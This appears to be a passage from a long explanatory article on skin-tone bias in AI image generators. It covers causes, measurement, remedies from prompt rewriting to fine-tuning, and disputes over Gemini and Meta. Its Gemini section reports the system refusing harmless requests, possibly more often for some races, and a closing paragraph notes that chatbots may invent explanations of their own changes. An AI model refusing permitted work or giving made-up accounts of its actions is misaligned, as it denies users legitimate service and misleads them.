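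The checker could then generate 200 images each for the prompts "a woman" and "a man" with the general preset, and repeat the run with "Fooocus V2" switched off. In further runs, the checker could switch off each of the other styles separately, then replace Juggernaut with the original Stable Diffusion XL while keeping everything else the same. According to the tutorial, unticking every style stops the expansion, but this also removes the fixed text, so that run would test all the styles together. Since version 2.4.0, the history log has included the full prompts, so the checker can see the words that GPT-2 added.

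Switching presets can change the checkpoint, styles, guidance and negative prompt all at once, so a different result doesn't show which of them caused the exclusion. If the new preset's checkpoint isn't on the computer, Fooocus by default loads an older one that the preset lists, and the user has to check the program's text output to find out which one loaded.

Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, so the cause of the white faces in the samples is unknown. The training data may well be the main cause, but the Tildes users ruled out the interface too quickly. Fooocus users can still type a request for darker skin, so the complaint doesn't involve a removed option.

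### Why edited photographs come out lighter

A photograph already shows the person's skin tone, but many programs lighten it when they edit the picture, because they discard part of the original and fill the gap with whatever the model usually generates.

In June 2020, a Twitter user gave a heavily pixelated picture of Barack Obama to PULSE, a program from Duke University, and it returned a sharp portrait of a man who looked white. PULSE searches the faces that StyleGAN, an older kind of image generator, can draw for one that matches the pixelated picture when shrunk to the same size. It doesn't recover the lost detail. PULSE can turn a 16-by-16 picture into one of 1,024 by 1,024, so each original pixel corresponds to 4,096 new ones. Many different faces fit, and a light-skinned man in dim light can shrink to nearly the same colours as a darker-skinned man in bright light.

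PULSE's developers acknowledged that it produced white faces much more often than others and thought the bias probably came from StyleGAN's training pictures. The artist Mario Klingemann started the search from different random points and got more varied faces from the same pixelated picture, which suggests the search was partly responsible. To separate the two causes, a researcher could first change only the search, then run the original search with a generator trained on a more balanced set of faces.

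Rona Wang, an Asian American MIT graduate, had a similar experience in July 2023. She uploaded a photograph to Playground AI, an image-generation website, and asked for a professional LinkedIn profile picture. The resulting image showed her with lighter skin and blue eyes. Suhail Doshi, the company's founder, replied that the models couldn't follow such instructions and would produce something generic.

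A common way to edit photographs with Stable Diffusion helps explain such results, though Playground may have used different settings. The program compresses the photograph into the usual grid, adds an amount of noise controlled by a strength setting, and then removes it while following the prompt. At a strength of 0.3 with 50 steps, the program runs only the last 15 steps and most of the face survives. At 0.9 it runs 45, and the model redraws nearly everything, including the skin. If the model associates "professional" with light-skinned people, it will tend to draw a light-skinned person when the prompt uses that word.

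A checker can test this by editing the same photograph with the same seed at several strengths. At a strength of zero, the program only compresses and expands the picture, so any lightening comes from the compression. The checker then compares "a professional profile photo" with "a photo of a person" at each higher strength. If both prompts lighten the skin equally, the word "professional" isn't the cause. The test needs photographs of many people, because one edit can't show whether the program treats darker-skinned people differently.

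Reface's Restyle had the same fault. Reface says it noticed the whitewashing itself and several users then confirmed it. The company blamed the model but improved the results within a few weeks by changing its own app, which had been sending commands that didn't preserve skin tone well enough. It published before-and-after examples, but no figures for how often the app still lightened people's skin.

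## Choosing a way to correct the defaults

If a preset is causing the problem, the maintainers can restore the darker skin tones by deleting a word from it. Bias in the model itself is harder to correct. There are five broad remedies, which require very different levels of access to the model.

| Remedy | What it changes | Who can apply it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin-tone menu or slider | The interface | Whoever maintains the interface | Design and testing |
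| Prompt rewriting | The text that reaches the model | Whoever maintains the interface or runs the service | Wrong pictures when the rewriter misreads a prompt |
| Guidance during generation | The noise removal | Anyone who can run and alter the model's code | Slower generation, sometimes worse pictures |
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights | Anyone with the weights and powerful graphics cards | Days of computing for each version |
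| New training data | What the model learns from | The developer | Collecting pictures and training again |

### Skin-tone menus

In a forum post titled *choosing skin tone*, an Adobe user asked for a sliding bar to adjust skin tone, "rather than generating hoping for a result". A control like this is the most direct fix for people who know which tone they want. But a skin-tone menu often works by adding words to the prompt, so it can only produce tones that the model draws reliably on request. *TrueSkin* found gaps between the tones people asked for and the tones they got, so maintainers should test every menu option before offering it.

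A skin-tone menu changes results only for users who open it. Suppose 8 percent of the people a model generates have dark skin by default, and one user in ten opens the menu. Even if all of those users choose dark skin and get it, the overall share rises only to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.08, or 17.2 percent. A menu with "light" preselected may even make the default worse.

The list of entries can also exclude people. A menu with "porcelain", "fair", "light", "beige" and "dark" has four entries for light-skinned people and one for everyone else. Labels such as "African" and "European" tie a skin colour to an ancestry and probably to a set of facial features. A dark-skinned Tamil user would have to pick "African" to get the right colour, and could get the wrong facial features. People of mixed ancestry may find no label that fits.

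Unlabelled colour swatches avoid most of these problems. The ten Monk tones are a reasonable starting point, although a model may not be able to draw ten distinct tones, in which case a shorter menu is better. The menu also needs an "any" option for people who have no preference, and its designer still has to choose a default by deciding what "any" produces.

### OpenAI's change to DALL-E 2

The best-known case of prompt rewriting is a change that OpenAI made to its image generator DALL-E 2 on 18 July 2022 so that its pictures would reflect the world's population more accurately. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced the technique, which applies to prompts such as "firefighter" that mention a person but no race or gender. In the company's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after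 the change. OpenAI published neither the method nor the percentages behind that ratio, so the rise could have been from 1 to 12 percent or from 8 to 96 percent.

Users quickly worked out that DALL-E 2 was probably adding words to their prompts. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts that Andy Baio, a Twitter user, typed the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" on the day of the announcement and got images of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". If the service had quietly added a word to the end of the prompt, the model would have treated that word as the text of the sign. *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (New Scientist, 2022) reports that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for a person holding "a sign that says" and got a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK".

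This was good evidence, because image generators at the time rarely wrote legible words that weren't in the prompt. An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that the service added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, with weights based on the world's population. The signs couldn't show how often it did so, or how the added words affected skin tone.

Offert and Phan object that OpenAI changed users' prompts and left the model as it was, though they accept that the pictures visibly improved. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change a "sticking plaster". Someone who needs a picture of a firefighter may not care which part of the system produced the variety, but a company that builds its own product on the same model without the prompt rewriter gets the old defaults back.

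It is also difficult for a rewriter to judge when a prompt has left someone's appearance open. "A Viking" and "my Korean grandmother at 80" both imply an appearance, but only the second names an ethnicity. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* (2024) describes some tools that still showed little diversity and others that added it where it was inappropriate, as Google's Gemini did with historical figures. An Australian Academy of the Humanities article calls such fixes "extremely brittle", but adds that they are often all that companies have.

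Prompt rewriters can also cover one kind of diversity and miss another. The media scholar Roland Meyer told Science News Explores (*AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes*) that a rewriter may add words such as "Black father" or "Asian mother" to a request for a family. Pratyusha Kalluri, one of the auditors who studied Stable Diffusion in 2023, compares such fixes to a game of whack-a-mole. In Kalluri's research, none of the generated families seemed to have two mothers or two fathers.

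The most avoidable fault in OpenAI's version was its secrecy. A service can show users the rewritten prompt and let them edit it, so they don't have to request images of blank signs to discover the changes.

### Working out what a rewriter will do

Suppose again that 8 percent of a model's people have dark skin. A rewriter adds a request for dark skin to 30 percent of prompts, chosen at random. The model follows the request 90 percent of the time and draws light skin when it fails. The new share is

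0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.08 = 0.326

or 32.6 percent. If the maintainers want a particular share, they can rearrange the formula:

fraction of prompts to rewrite = (target − 0.08) / (0.90 − 0.08)

A target of 14 percent requires rewriting about 7 percent of prompts, and a target of 25 percent requires rewriting about 21 percent. Rewriting cannot raise the share above 90 percent, because the model fails to follow the other 10 percent of requests.

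The same rule causes errors when a prompt already specifies a different appearance, such as "a pale, freckled Irish dancer". If the rewriter treats that prompt like any other and the model follows the added words equally often, 27 percent of the pictures (0.30 × 0.90) will be wrong. If the rewriter recognised 95 percent of such prompts and left them alone, only about 1.4 percent of the pictures would be wrong. Most of the work in building a rewriter should therefore go into recognising these prompts.

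A fixed rule also leaves much of the difference between occupations in place. If the model originally gave 8 percent of lawyers and 60 percent of cleaners dark skin, the rewriter would raise those shares to 32.6 and 69 percent. The gap would shrink from 52 points to about 36, and dark-skinned cleaners would become even more common. A better method names a tone in every open prompt, light tones included, and draws the tones at random in the chosen proportions. The original default then matters only when the model fails to follow the request.

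### Steering the picture as it forms

*Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) changes the noise removal and leaves the user's prompt as it is. The program checks the prompt against a lookup table of words known to produce biased pictures, such as "firefighter". For each match, the table holds a pair of instructions, such as "female person" and "male person". The program picks one of the pair at random, then steers the picture towards it and away from the other. The odds of the draw are set to match the target shares, such as 50 to 50 or 70 to 30.

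The program calculates the noise with the usual guidance formula, then adds a term that steers the picture toward one instruction and away from the other. The network calculates this term from the two instructions after the text encoder turns them into numbers. With the same seed, the corrected picture usually keeps the composition of the original, and mainly the person changes.

Friedrich and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with more than 150 occupations and 250 pictures for each. They counted a result as fair if a classifier labeled 46 to 54 percent of the people as female. The median ended up inside that range both for occupations that leaned female in the training data and for those that leaned male. Individual occupations varied more. The results for "dishwasher" were poor, probably because the word also means a machine. With 250 pictures per occupation, chance can move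 a result by about 6 points either way, so an occupation that lands inside the range might not belong there.

Those numbers all concern gender. For skin tone, Friedrich and colleagues show only sample pictures, including a more varied set of firefighters. In another set, they steered the prompt "a photo of a woman" with labels such as "African" and "Indian", which changed hair, lips, noses and chins as well as skin. The method can clearly affect skin tone, but the paper doesn't report how reliably it does so.

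### Fine-tuning with a target

Fair Diffusion needs someone to list the affected words beforehand. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) instead trains the model further to produce a chosen mix of people for occupations nobody has listed.

In each round of training, Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates a batch of pictures for one prompt (32 in the race experiment). A face detector finds the largest face in each picture, and a classifier estimates the probability that the face belongs to each of four racial groups. The program then draws 32 labels at random from the target mix and assigns them to the pictures in the way that requires the least change overall. If 28 faces in a batch look white but only about eight of the labels are white, the faces that look least white get the other labels. The program averages over many possible draws of labels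 and skips any picture whose best label is uncertain.

The training then penalises the model when a face doesn't match its assigned label, when the new picture differs from the one the original model generated from the same noise, and when a face doesn't resemble any real face in a reference collection. The second penalty is weaker for faces that need to change.

To reduce these penalties, the program has to trace each one back through about 20 rounds of noise removal and work out which weights to adjust. The exact calculation failed because small effects multiplied from round to round until they outweighed everything else. Shen and colleagues solved this by treating each round as if the earlier ones were fixed. They adjusted only a small set of added weights in the text encoder. The race experiment took 12,000 training steps, or about 48 hours on eight Nvidia A100 graphics cards.

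They trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. Their measure of bias is the average difference in share between every pair of groups. For race it fell from 0.42 to 0.12. A model would score 0.42 if one group made up 88 percent of its people and the other three 4 percent each, and 0.12 if the shares were 43 percent and 19 percent each. Correcting race alone slightly increased gender bias, from 0.67 to 0.74, but correcting both together reduced racial bias to 0.09 and gender bias to 0.16. In another run they also set a target of 25 percent older people, and got 24.8 percent on average.

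The improvement was smaller for prompts unlike the training prompts. On 40 freely worded occupation prompts, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting", racial bias fell only from 0.39 to 0.30. For a prompt asking for a beautiful painting of a woman, the corrected model drew more Asian women but no more Black or Indian women. Shen and colleagues also noticed some unnatural skin texture and a poorer likeness of the rapper Snoop Dogg, although this was the lead author's impression of a small number of pictures.

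A more basic weakness is the method's four racial groups. Shen and colleagues put White, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one group because classifiers could not reliably tell some of the original categories apart. A model could therefore meet the target without ever drawing a Middle Eastern or Latino person. The method also has no category for people of mixed ancestry, which Shen and colleagues acknowledge. Because the classifier sorts faces by race, a model could also meet the target by giving every Black person the same very dark skin, which is roughly what Stable Diffusion XL already does.

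### What later tests found

Other researchers have since tested both methods, usually to show that their own was better. *LightFair* retested them on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Fair Diffusion barely reduced racial bias, from 0.54 to 0.50, and made gender bias worse, from 0.73 to 0.79. Shen and colleagues' method reduced racial bias to 0.20. *LightFair*, which adjusts the text encoder with less computation, reduced it to 0.18. But on version 2.1, *LightFair* reduced racial bias only from 0.63 to 0.40, so a method that works well on one version may not work as well on another.

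The settings may explain part of Fair Diffusion's poor results. In *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs*, Bochernitsan, Barros and Kupssinskü (2025) tested Fair Diffusion, another correction method and FLUX, each with 50 combinations of settings and 100 pictures per combination. They scored each combination on the diversity of the people and on how well the pictures matched the prompt. For most of the standard settings, some other combination did at least as well on both scores and better on one. A developer can therefore sometimes get more diversity by trying other settings, without making the pictures match the prompt less well. However, the tests used a single prompt, "The face of a nurse", and steered Fair Diffusion only on gender.

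Many older methods are hard to apply to newer models. They adjust either the cross-attention, through which the prompt influences the picture, or a narrow middle layer of the network. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 have neither part in the old form, because they process the text and the picture together in one stack of layers. *FairFlow* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the layers that most affect a person's appearance. It runs two prompts with the same seed, copies one layer's output from one run into the other, and measures how much the picture changes. It then learns a correction for each attribute and adds it at the most influential layers during the first 30 percent of the noise removal.

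They compared the result with four other methods on 100 occupations. The balance score in the table runs from 0, when every person belongs to the same racial group, to 1, when all groups are equally common.

| Method | Racial balance, FLUX.1-dev | Racial balance, Stable Diffusion 3 | Picture quality, Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.164 | 0.176 | 0.749 |
| Instructions added to the prompt | 0.464 | 0.468 | 0.475 |
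| *FairImagen*, which neutralises the prompt's numbers | 0.224 | 0.218 | 0.717 |
| Fine-tuning of bias-related neurons | 0.245 | 0.160 | 0.738 |
| *FairFlow* | 0.489 | 0.656 | 0.736 |

Adding instructions to the prompt did nearly as well as *FairFlow* on FLUX, with no loss of quality, but it ruined the pictures on Stable Diffusion 3. Chen and colleagues label this method Fair Diffusion, but they tested only the idea of adding instructions, so the result is better evidence about prompt rewriting than about Fair Diffusion's original steering method. Anyone planning to use a prompt rewriter should check picture quality on the exact model they will use it with.

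*FairFlow* has the best scores, but its explanation for them is less certain than the scores themselves. When Chen and colleagues added the corrections at randomly chosen layers of Stable Diffusion 3, racial balance still reached 0.506. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from steering the image at all, with a smaller part coming from the careful choice of layers.

Developers' results from testing their own methods should be treated with some caution. *FairImagen* (2025) reports the best balance of fairness, accuracy and quality among the methods it compared, but in Chen and colleagues' test the method hardly changed the racial mix. *Debias Anything*, from October 2026, reports a gap of only 0.008 between the racial shares it aimed for and those it achieved. That figure comes from a single run of 10,000 pictures on a model that generates only faces. The researchers corrected their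 gender results for the classifier's errors but couldn't do the same for race. The only text-to-image model they tested was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is four years old.

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that there is no standard benchmark for these corrections and that the code for some important methods isn't available. The comparisons described here all counted people by gender or race rather than skin tone, so a developer who wants to correct skin tone will have to measure it separately.

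### New training data

Better training pictures could change what the model has learned instead of working around it, as the other remedies do. They might also help with faults that steering can't fix. Smith and colleagues suggest, for example, that the compression step in models like Stable Diffusion may discard fine detail in skin tones that were rare in training, in which case rewriting the prompt couldn't restore it.

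The evidence from OpenAI concerns gender. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that models trained on filtered pictures sometimes drew more men and fewer women than models trained on the full set, and that OpenAI developed a technique to offset this. For DALL·E 3, the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and added narrower ones. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

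In principle, the same could work for skin tone. In the earlier example, a filter wrongly rejected 15 percent of harmless pictures of dark-skinned people and 5 percent of the rest. Weighting each surviving picture of a dark-skinned person by 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12, during training would restore the original share of such pictures. If that share was already small before filtering, the developer would need more pictures of dark-skinned people or a much larger weight, but a large weight trains the model repeatedly on the same few people.

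Collecting more pictures raises its own problems. According to the Australian Academy of the Humanities article, Google tried to improve a face-recognition dataset by offering gift cards to homeless people with dark skin in exchange for their biometric data. Retraining is also expensive, and it sets one mix of people for every user. Friedrich and colleagues note that each definition of fairness would need its own dataset and model. New data therefore makes most sense when a developer plans to train a new model anyway, and when tests show that the current one draws dark skin badly even on request.

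### Deciding what mix to aim for

Every remedy needs a target mix of skin tones. Even a menu that lets users choose a skin tone needs one if it includes an "any" option. Researchers have given little guidance on choosing a target. Smith and colleagues found that papers on fairness in image generation rarely justify the targets they use. *FairGen* (2025) describes a way to steer a model towards any mix, but leaves the question of which mix is fair outside its scope.

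One option is to match a real population, and the best argument for it is accuracy. Studies that Smith and colleagues cite found that pictures can change people's beliefs about how common a group is, so a generator that reproduces the actual mix of skin tones among surgeons at least doesn't mislead anyone. Existing models are far from this. In one audit that the survey describes, only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5 percentage points of US workforce figures. But if few of a country's lawyers have dark skin because law schools used to reject dark-skinned applicants, a generator that matches the figures will keep presenting the effects of that discrimination as normal. OpenAI's choice to match the world's population avoids that problem but ignores the setting of the picture.

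Equal shares need no statistics, and anyone can check them. Small groups also appear as often as large ones, which helps people who almost never see themselves in the pictures. However, someone has to choose the groups, and each group's share depends on that choice. *LightFair* used White, Black and Asian, so an equal share for Black people was a third. With Shen and colleagues' four groups, it was a quarter, and White, Middle Eastern and Latino people shared another quarter. Skin-tone scales have the same problem.

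The mix could also vary by place. A teacher in Lagos who asks for "children in a classroom" probably wants children who look like the class, and a worldwide mix would give many of them lighter skin. Friedrich and colleagues mention using job statistics from the user's country. But a designer in Oslo may be making a leaflet for Ghana. Local figures would also mean that dark-skinned users in a mostly light-skinned country would rarely see people who look like them in the pictures they request. It is safer to rely on places named in the prompt than on the user's location.

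Asking the user lets them fit the choice to the picture's purpose and hides nothing from them. Someone designing a recruitment poster for a fire service might deliberately show more dark-skinned firefighters than the service employs, which Friedrich and colleagues regard as a possible use of their method. They also acknowledge that people could use the same control to reduce diversity. In practice, most people skip questions when they can, so the program still needs a default for when they don't answer.

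A tool can combine these options. A sensible one would first follow any appearance that the prompt states or clearly implies, then consider any place or period it names. When the prompt gives none of these details, the tool would draw from a broad mix of skin tones, which the company publishes and the user can change. Reasonable people will disagree about the exact proportions, but for a prompt as open as "a doctor", a broad mix seems easier to defend than one country's employment figures, because the user hasn't asked for a typical doctor from that country.

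The developer also has to decide how close the model must come to the target. Smith and colleagues distinguish between naming a target and setting a threshold that a model can pass or fail, and they found that few papers set a threshold. A usable threshold might require 25 to 35 percent of people to have dark skin for each of 50 occupations, with the whole confidence interval inside that range. With 100 pictures per occupation, a model that gave exactly 30 percent of people dark skin would fail, because the interval runs from about 22 to 40 percent. It would barely pass with 400 pictures per occupation, which shrink the interval to about 26 to 35 percent.

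## Public disputes and what the companies reversed

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from drawing people, about three weeks after introducing the feature. The company had wanted Gemini to show a range of people, and users were getting images of Black popes and Asian Vikings. Six weeks later, users complained that Meta's generator wouldn't draw an Asian man with a white woman when they asked it to. President Trump cited the Gemini dispute in a 2025 order that now affects which AI systems the US government buys.

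### What users asked Gemini for

Gemini's image feature ran on the Imagen 2 model. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the company had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexual pictures and pictures of real people. He said Google also wanted variety, since someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. Results from other generators suggested that this might take work. The Australian Academy of the Humanities article cites a study in which DALL-E 2 drew white men 97 percent of the time for prompts such as "CEO" and "director".

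The tuning failed badly on prompts about the past. When people asked for America's founding fathers, Vikings, the Pope or German soldiers in 1943, the images showed almost exclusively Black, Asian, First Nations and other non-white people, according to the Australian Academy of the Humanities.

On 21 February, Frank J. Fleming, a writer for the satirical website The Babylon Bee, invited people on X to try to get a picture of a white man out of Gemini, which he hadn't managed to do. His screenshot showed that Gemini had answered a request for a pope with pictures of a South Asian woman and a Black man. *'It's Over! White People are Finished'* (Bowes, 2024) describes how the post spread to the message board 4chan, where others added their own attempts. One person asked for a Swedish couple, and two of the four pictures showed a Black man with a white woman. Another asked for eighth-century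 Catholic clergy, and two of the four pictures showed clergy who weren't white.

These screenshots prove that the errors happened, but not how often. If two out of four pictures contain an error, the method used for audits gives a plausible range of about 15 to 85 percent for the true rate. People also tend to post the strangest picture they get.

### The refusals

Users also complained that Gemini refused some requests for white people outright. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* linked to an earlier story with a headline about Gemini refusing to show pictures and achievements of white people. Gizmodo (2024) more cautiously called it an "apparent refusal".

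An image generator may draw the wrong person, such as a South Asian woman when asked for a pope, or refuse a request, such as by returning an error when asked for a white family. These are different faults, and a company could fix one without fixing the other. A user who gets an error may well conclude that the company objects to the request.

People often confused Gemini's default output with its refusals. Fleming's screenshot shows a prompt for a pope that didn't specify race, so it is evidence about the default. Someone on 4chan asked for Carthaginians from the second century BC "showcasing diverse genders and ethnicities" and got three pictures of dark-skinned people. Bowes describes this as an attempt to prove that Gemini avoided white people even when a user asked for diversity. The result is poor evidence of a refusal, because Carthage was in North Africa and the prompt didn't ask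 for anyone white.

### Google's pause and explanation

Google paused all pictures of people in Gemini on Thursday 22 February, the day after Fleming's post, and Raghavan's explanation followed on Friday. The pause applied to every skin tone, so the claim that Google "removed white people" from Gemini is wrong, as is the claim that it removed Black people.

Raghavan gave a cause for each of the two complaints. The tuning that added variety "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model had become much more cautious than Google intended, treating harmless prompts as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that Google hadn't wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any group, and that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one. Brookings quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying, "We definitely messed up on the image generation."

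Value the Markets' *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes 'overcompensate' for diversity*, apparently a copy of a news-agency report, calls this a "partial explanation", which seems fair. Raghavan didn't describe how the tuning worked, list the prompts that Gemini had refused, or give any figure for how often either fault occurred. The post also doesn't explain why nobody at Google had noticed the problem before the launch, even though asking for a pope is an ordinary test.

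### Mistake, discrimination or patch

Google's account of a reasonable aim carried out badly explains the historical pictures well. If the tuning added variety for nearly every prompt about people, including prompts that already implied an appearance, then pictures of 1943 soldiers would be as racially mixed as pictures of football players.

Too much caution explains why Gemini refused harmless prompts, but not why it refused requests for white people more often than others. Perhaps the model had learned to connect phrases such as "white people" with racist writing and so treated them as a warning sign, but that's a guess Google never confirmed.

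Some critics thought the pictures showed discrimination against white people, and that Google had intended it. The Australian Academy of the Humanities article reports that conservative commentators took the errors as proof of a "woke" agenda inside the company, and that Elon Musk called the programming "anti-civilisational". The claim about intent needs different evidence from the claim about discrimination. Nothing in the screenshots shows that Google set out to exclude white people, Raghavan denied it, and some of the pictures that users posted as proof included white people, among them the women in the Swedish couples.

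The other claim is that Gemini treated requests differently according to race, which could be true whatever Google intended. If the program drew "a Black family" and refused "a white family", it gave the second user worse service because of the race named in the prompt. Google conceded that this would be a fault when it gave the example of the veterinarian.

A simple test could have measured how much more often Gemini refused image requests for some races than for others. The tester would write pairs of prompts that differ only in the race named, send each prompt 50 times in new sessions, and count the refusals. If Gemini refused 20 of 50 requests for a white couple and 1 of 50 for a Black couple, chance or general caution could not reasonably explain the difference. Nobody seems to have published such a count before Google paused the feature, and nobody outside Google could make one afterward.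 Unequal refusals are plausible, and several news reports describe them, but the size of the difference is unknown.

A third explanation, from the Australian Academy of the Humanities article, is that Google put a brittle fix on top of a biased model. According to the article, it isn't certain how Google did this, but the company probably rewrote users' prompts, as OpenAI had done with DALL-E 2, and left the training data alone. Raghavan's post gives this some support. It describes Gemini as a product separate from Google's underlying models, with the image feature "built on top of" Imagen 2, which suggests that Google made the correction in the app. But the word "tuned" in the post could also refer to further training, so the method remains unclear.

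Later results support the other half of this explanation, that the underlying bias remained. Mucher and colleagues found that Imagen 4 Fast drew few Black people. That model is newer and a cheaper version, so it is only roughly comparable, but a company that had removed the bias from its training data by 2024 would be unlikely to release a model like that afterwards.

Google's account and the Academy's are compatible, because a company can have a sensible aim, choose a crude method and fail to test it. This explains the historical pictures better than a plan to exclude white people does, but it doesn't settle whether the refusals were racially lopsided.

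### How 4chan used the pictures

Bowes studied posts on 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where a user had uploaded Fleming's screenshot with the caption "IT'S OVER! White people are finished". Some users blamed Indian engineers in racist terms. Others claimed that Jews had designed AI to replace the white population, a version of the "Great Replacement" conspiracy theory. One user replied with a call for pogroms. Users also made antisemitic pictures with image generators, which they complained were a weapon against them.

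The posts show how quickly a software fault became propaganda. They can't show that the Gemini pictures converted anyone, because most come from one discussion on a board already known for such material. The Australian Academy of the Humanities article points out that, in the wider reaction, some viewers treated the pictures as evidence of a conspiracy even though they were obviously false, whereas people usually worry about fake pictures that look convincing.

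### The return of people to Gemini

Google brought back pictures of people in stages. In August 2024, it announced in *New in Gemini* that they would return with a new model, Imagen 3, first for paying customers and in English. In a statement that 9to5Google reproduced, Google credited technical improvements, better sets of test prompts, clearer product principles and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. It added that not every picture would be perfect.

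The new version of Gemini wouldn't draw photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, or any pictures of minors. The ban on minors meant nobody could generate a picture of a class of schoolchildren or check how Gemini would draw one.

For a while, free users could make pictures with Imagen 3, but not of people. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini can finally make images again* put the price of generating people at $19 a month. 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* later reported that the feature was starting to work without a subscription. Tess Ryan dated that change to February 2025 and said it was reaching US users gradually. So subscribers had waited about six months for it, and many free users about a year.

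The image generator Google restored may have a different fault. In Balestri's 2026 audit, the software classed none of Gemini Flash 2.5 Image's faces as Black. The audit was narrow, using only four neutral prompts, and the model may behave differently in the Gemini app. But Google said in 2024 that it wanted ordinary prompts to produce a range of people. If it dropped the old correction because it made pictures of popes inaccurate, it seems to have also lost the benefit for prompts where variety made sense.

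### Meta and the couples it wouldn't draw

On 3 April 2024, The Verge published Mia Sato's account of trying to get Meta's image generator to show an Asian person with a white partner or friend. Sato tried dozens of times and succeeded once. PetaPixel's *Meta’s AI Image Generator Is Horrible at Generating Mixed-Race Couples* (2024) quotes several of the prompts, including "Asian man and white wife". Others asked for an Asian man with a Caucasian friend or an Asian woman with a Caucasian husband.

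Other journalists got the same result. PetaPixel asked for an Asian man with a white wife and got Asian couples. CNN's *Meta’s AI image generator really struggles with the concept of interracial couples* reports that when a CNN reporter asked for the same thing that Thursday, the tool returned several pictures of an East Asian man with an East Asian woman. The Meta complaint is better documented than the Gemini refusals because three newsrooms used nearly the same prompt and described the results.

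Brookings lists Meta's generator alongside Gemini among diversity fixes that backfired. The complaint that Meta's tool failed to draw mixed-race couples doesn't fit that description, because a tool that added variety should have been more likely to draw them. The users had also named both races in their prompts, so the failure had nothing to do with what the tool draws when no race is specified.

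More likely, the model didn't keep the two descriptions separate. To draw this couple, it has to apply "Asian" to one person and "white" to the other. In Stable Diffusion, nothing forces "Asian" to affect only the man. If Meta's model worked in a similar way, the word could easily have affected both people. Captions that rarely mention whiteness may have made the problem worse by teaching the model a strong meaning for "Asian" and a weak one for "white".

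Asking for a red-haired man with a black-haired wife would help to check this. If both people came out with the same hair, that would suggest the model has trouble keeping any two descriptions apart. If the hair was right but the races were still wrong, the training pictures of couples would be the more likely cause.

The AI monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, classed the case as an "AI incident". Its entry, *Meta's AI Image Generator Criticized for Racial Bias in Depicting Mixed-Race Couples* (2024), describes the harm as representational and possibly a violation of rights. The entry labels this reasoning as AI-generated, so it shouldn't count as a legal opinion.

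Meta doesn't seem to have explained publicly what went wrong or what it changed. NextShark's *Meta’s AI finally imagines an Asian man and a white woman together* reported that by 10 April the tool could draw the pair but still failed on some prompts.

Meta probably did change something, given the timing and the publicity, but the reports can't establish how much better the tool became. Suppose Sato made 30 attempts with one success. The true success rate could then have been as high as about 17 percent. At that rate, a tester who made ten attempts a week later would get at least one correct picture about 84 percent of the time, even if Meta had changed nothing. A few correct pictures are therefore weak evidence of a repair, and a convincing test would need 50 or 100 attempts at each prompt.

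### Complaints from 2025 and 2026

More recent complaints have often concerned photographs of real people. Michelle (2026) reports in *Nigerian-Australian Model Says AI Lightened His Skin And Eyes* that Elii Emeghebo, a Nigerian-Australian model, accuses the menswear retailer Peter Jackson of using AI to lighten his skin and eyes in a campaign. At the end of June, Caldwell (2026) reported in *Nigerian model files lawsuit against suit company that used AI* that he was taking the company to court.

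The accusation is technically plausible. In Seo and colleagues' tests, three AI editors lightened the skin of most Black sitters without being asked to, so a retailer could lighten a model's skin by asking only for a new suit or background. To determine whether this retailer did so, and whether anyone there noticed before publication, a court could examine the original photographs, the edited files and any record of the prompts. Critics of Gemini and Meta had less evidence to examine, because a generated image, such as one of a pope, has no original to compare it with.

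In September 2026 a Stanford student complained that AI edits had changed his race and gender in a picture promoting the university's dining services, according to IBTimes UK's *Stanford Student Says Ad Left Him Feeling 'Erased' After AI Edits* (2026). If he is right, the software went beyond lightening his skin and effectively replaced him with someone else. As with the menswear campaign, the organisation that published the picture had chosen to use it, so the software's maker may not be the only one at fault.

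Critics have also complained that Google's Nano Banana Pro draws "white saviour" pictures, in which white helpers appear among poor Black people. No audit seems to have measured how often this happens. Google DeepMind says it tests the model for "representation", but others can't verify this from its statement alone.

An ordinary skin-tone count could easily miss this fault. If 100 pictures of a volunteer with children in an African village each showed one white adult and four Black children, 80 percent of the people would have dark skin, which looks like excellent representation. An auditor would have to record each person's role as well as their skin tone, and compare the helpers with the people receiving help. It would also help to run the prompt with "in Norway" instead of the African village, to see whether the helpers ever come from somewhere else.

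Complaints that resemble the Gemini case also continue. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the frustration of asking ChatGPT for particular people and getting different ones. Automatic prompt rewriting may be responsible, but the article warns that some of its evidence comes from older tools, and that the cause can't be determined from a bad picture or from the chatbot's own explanation. A chatbot asked why it changed someone's race will usually give an answer, but may have made it up.

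### How the Gemini case reached US policy

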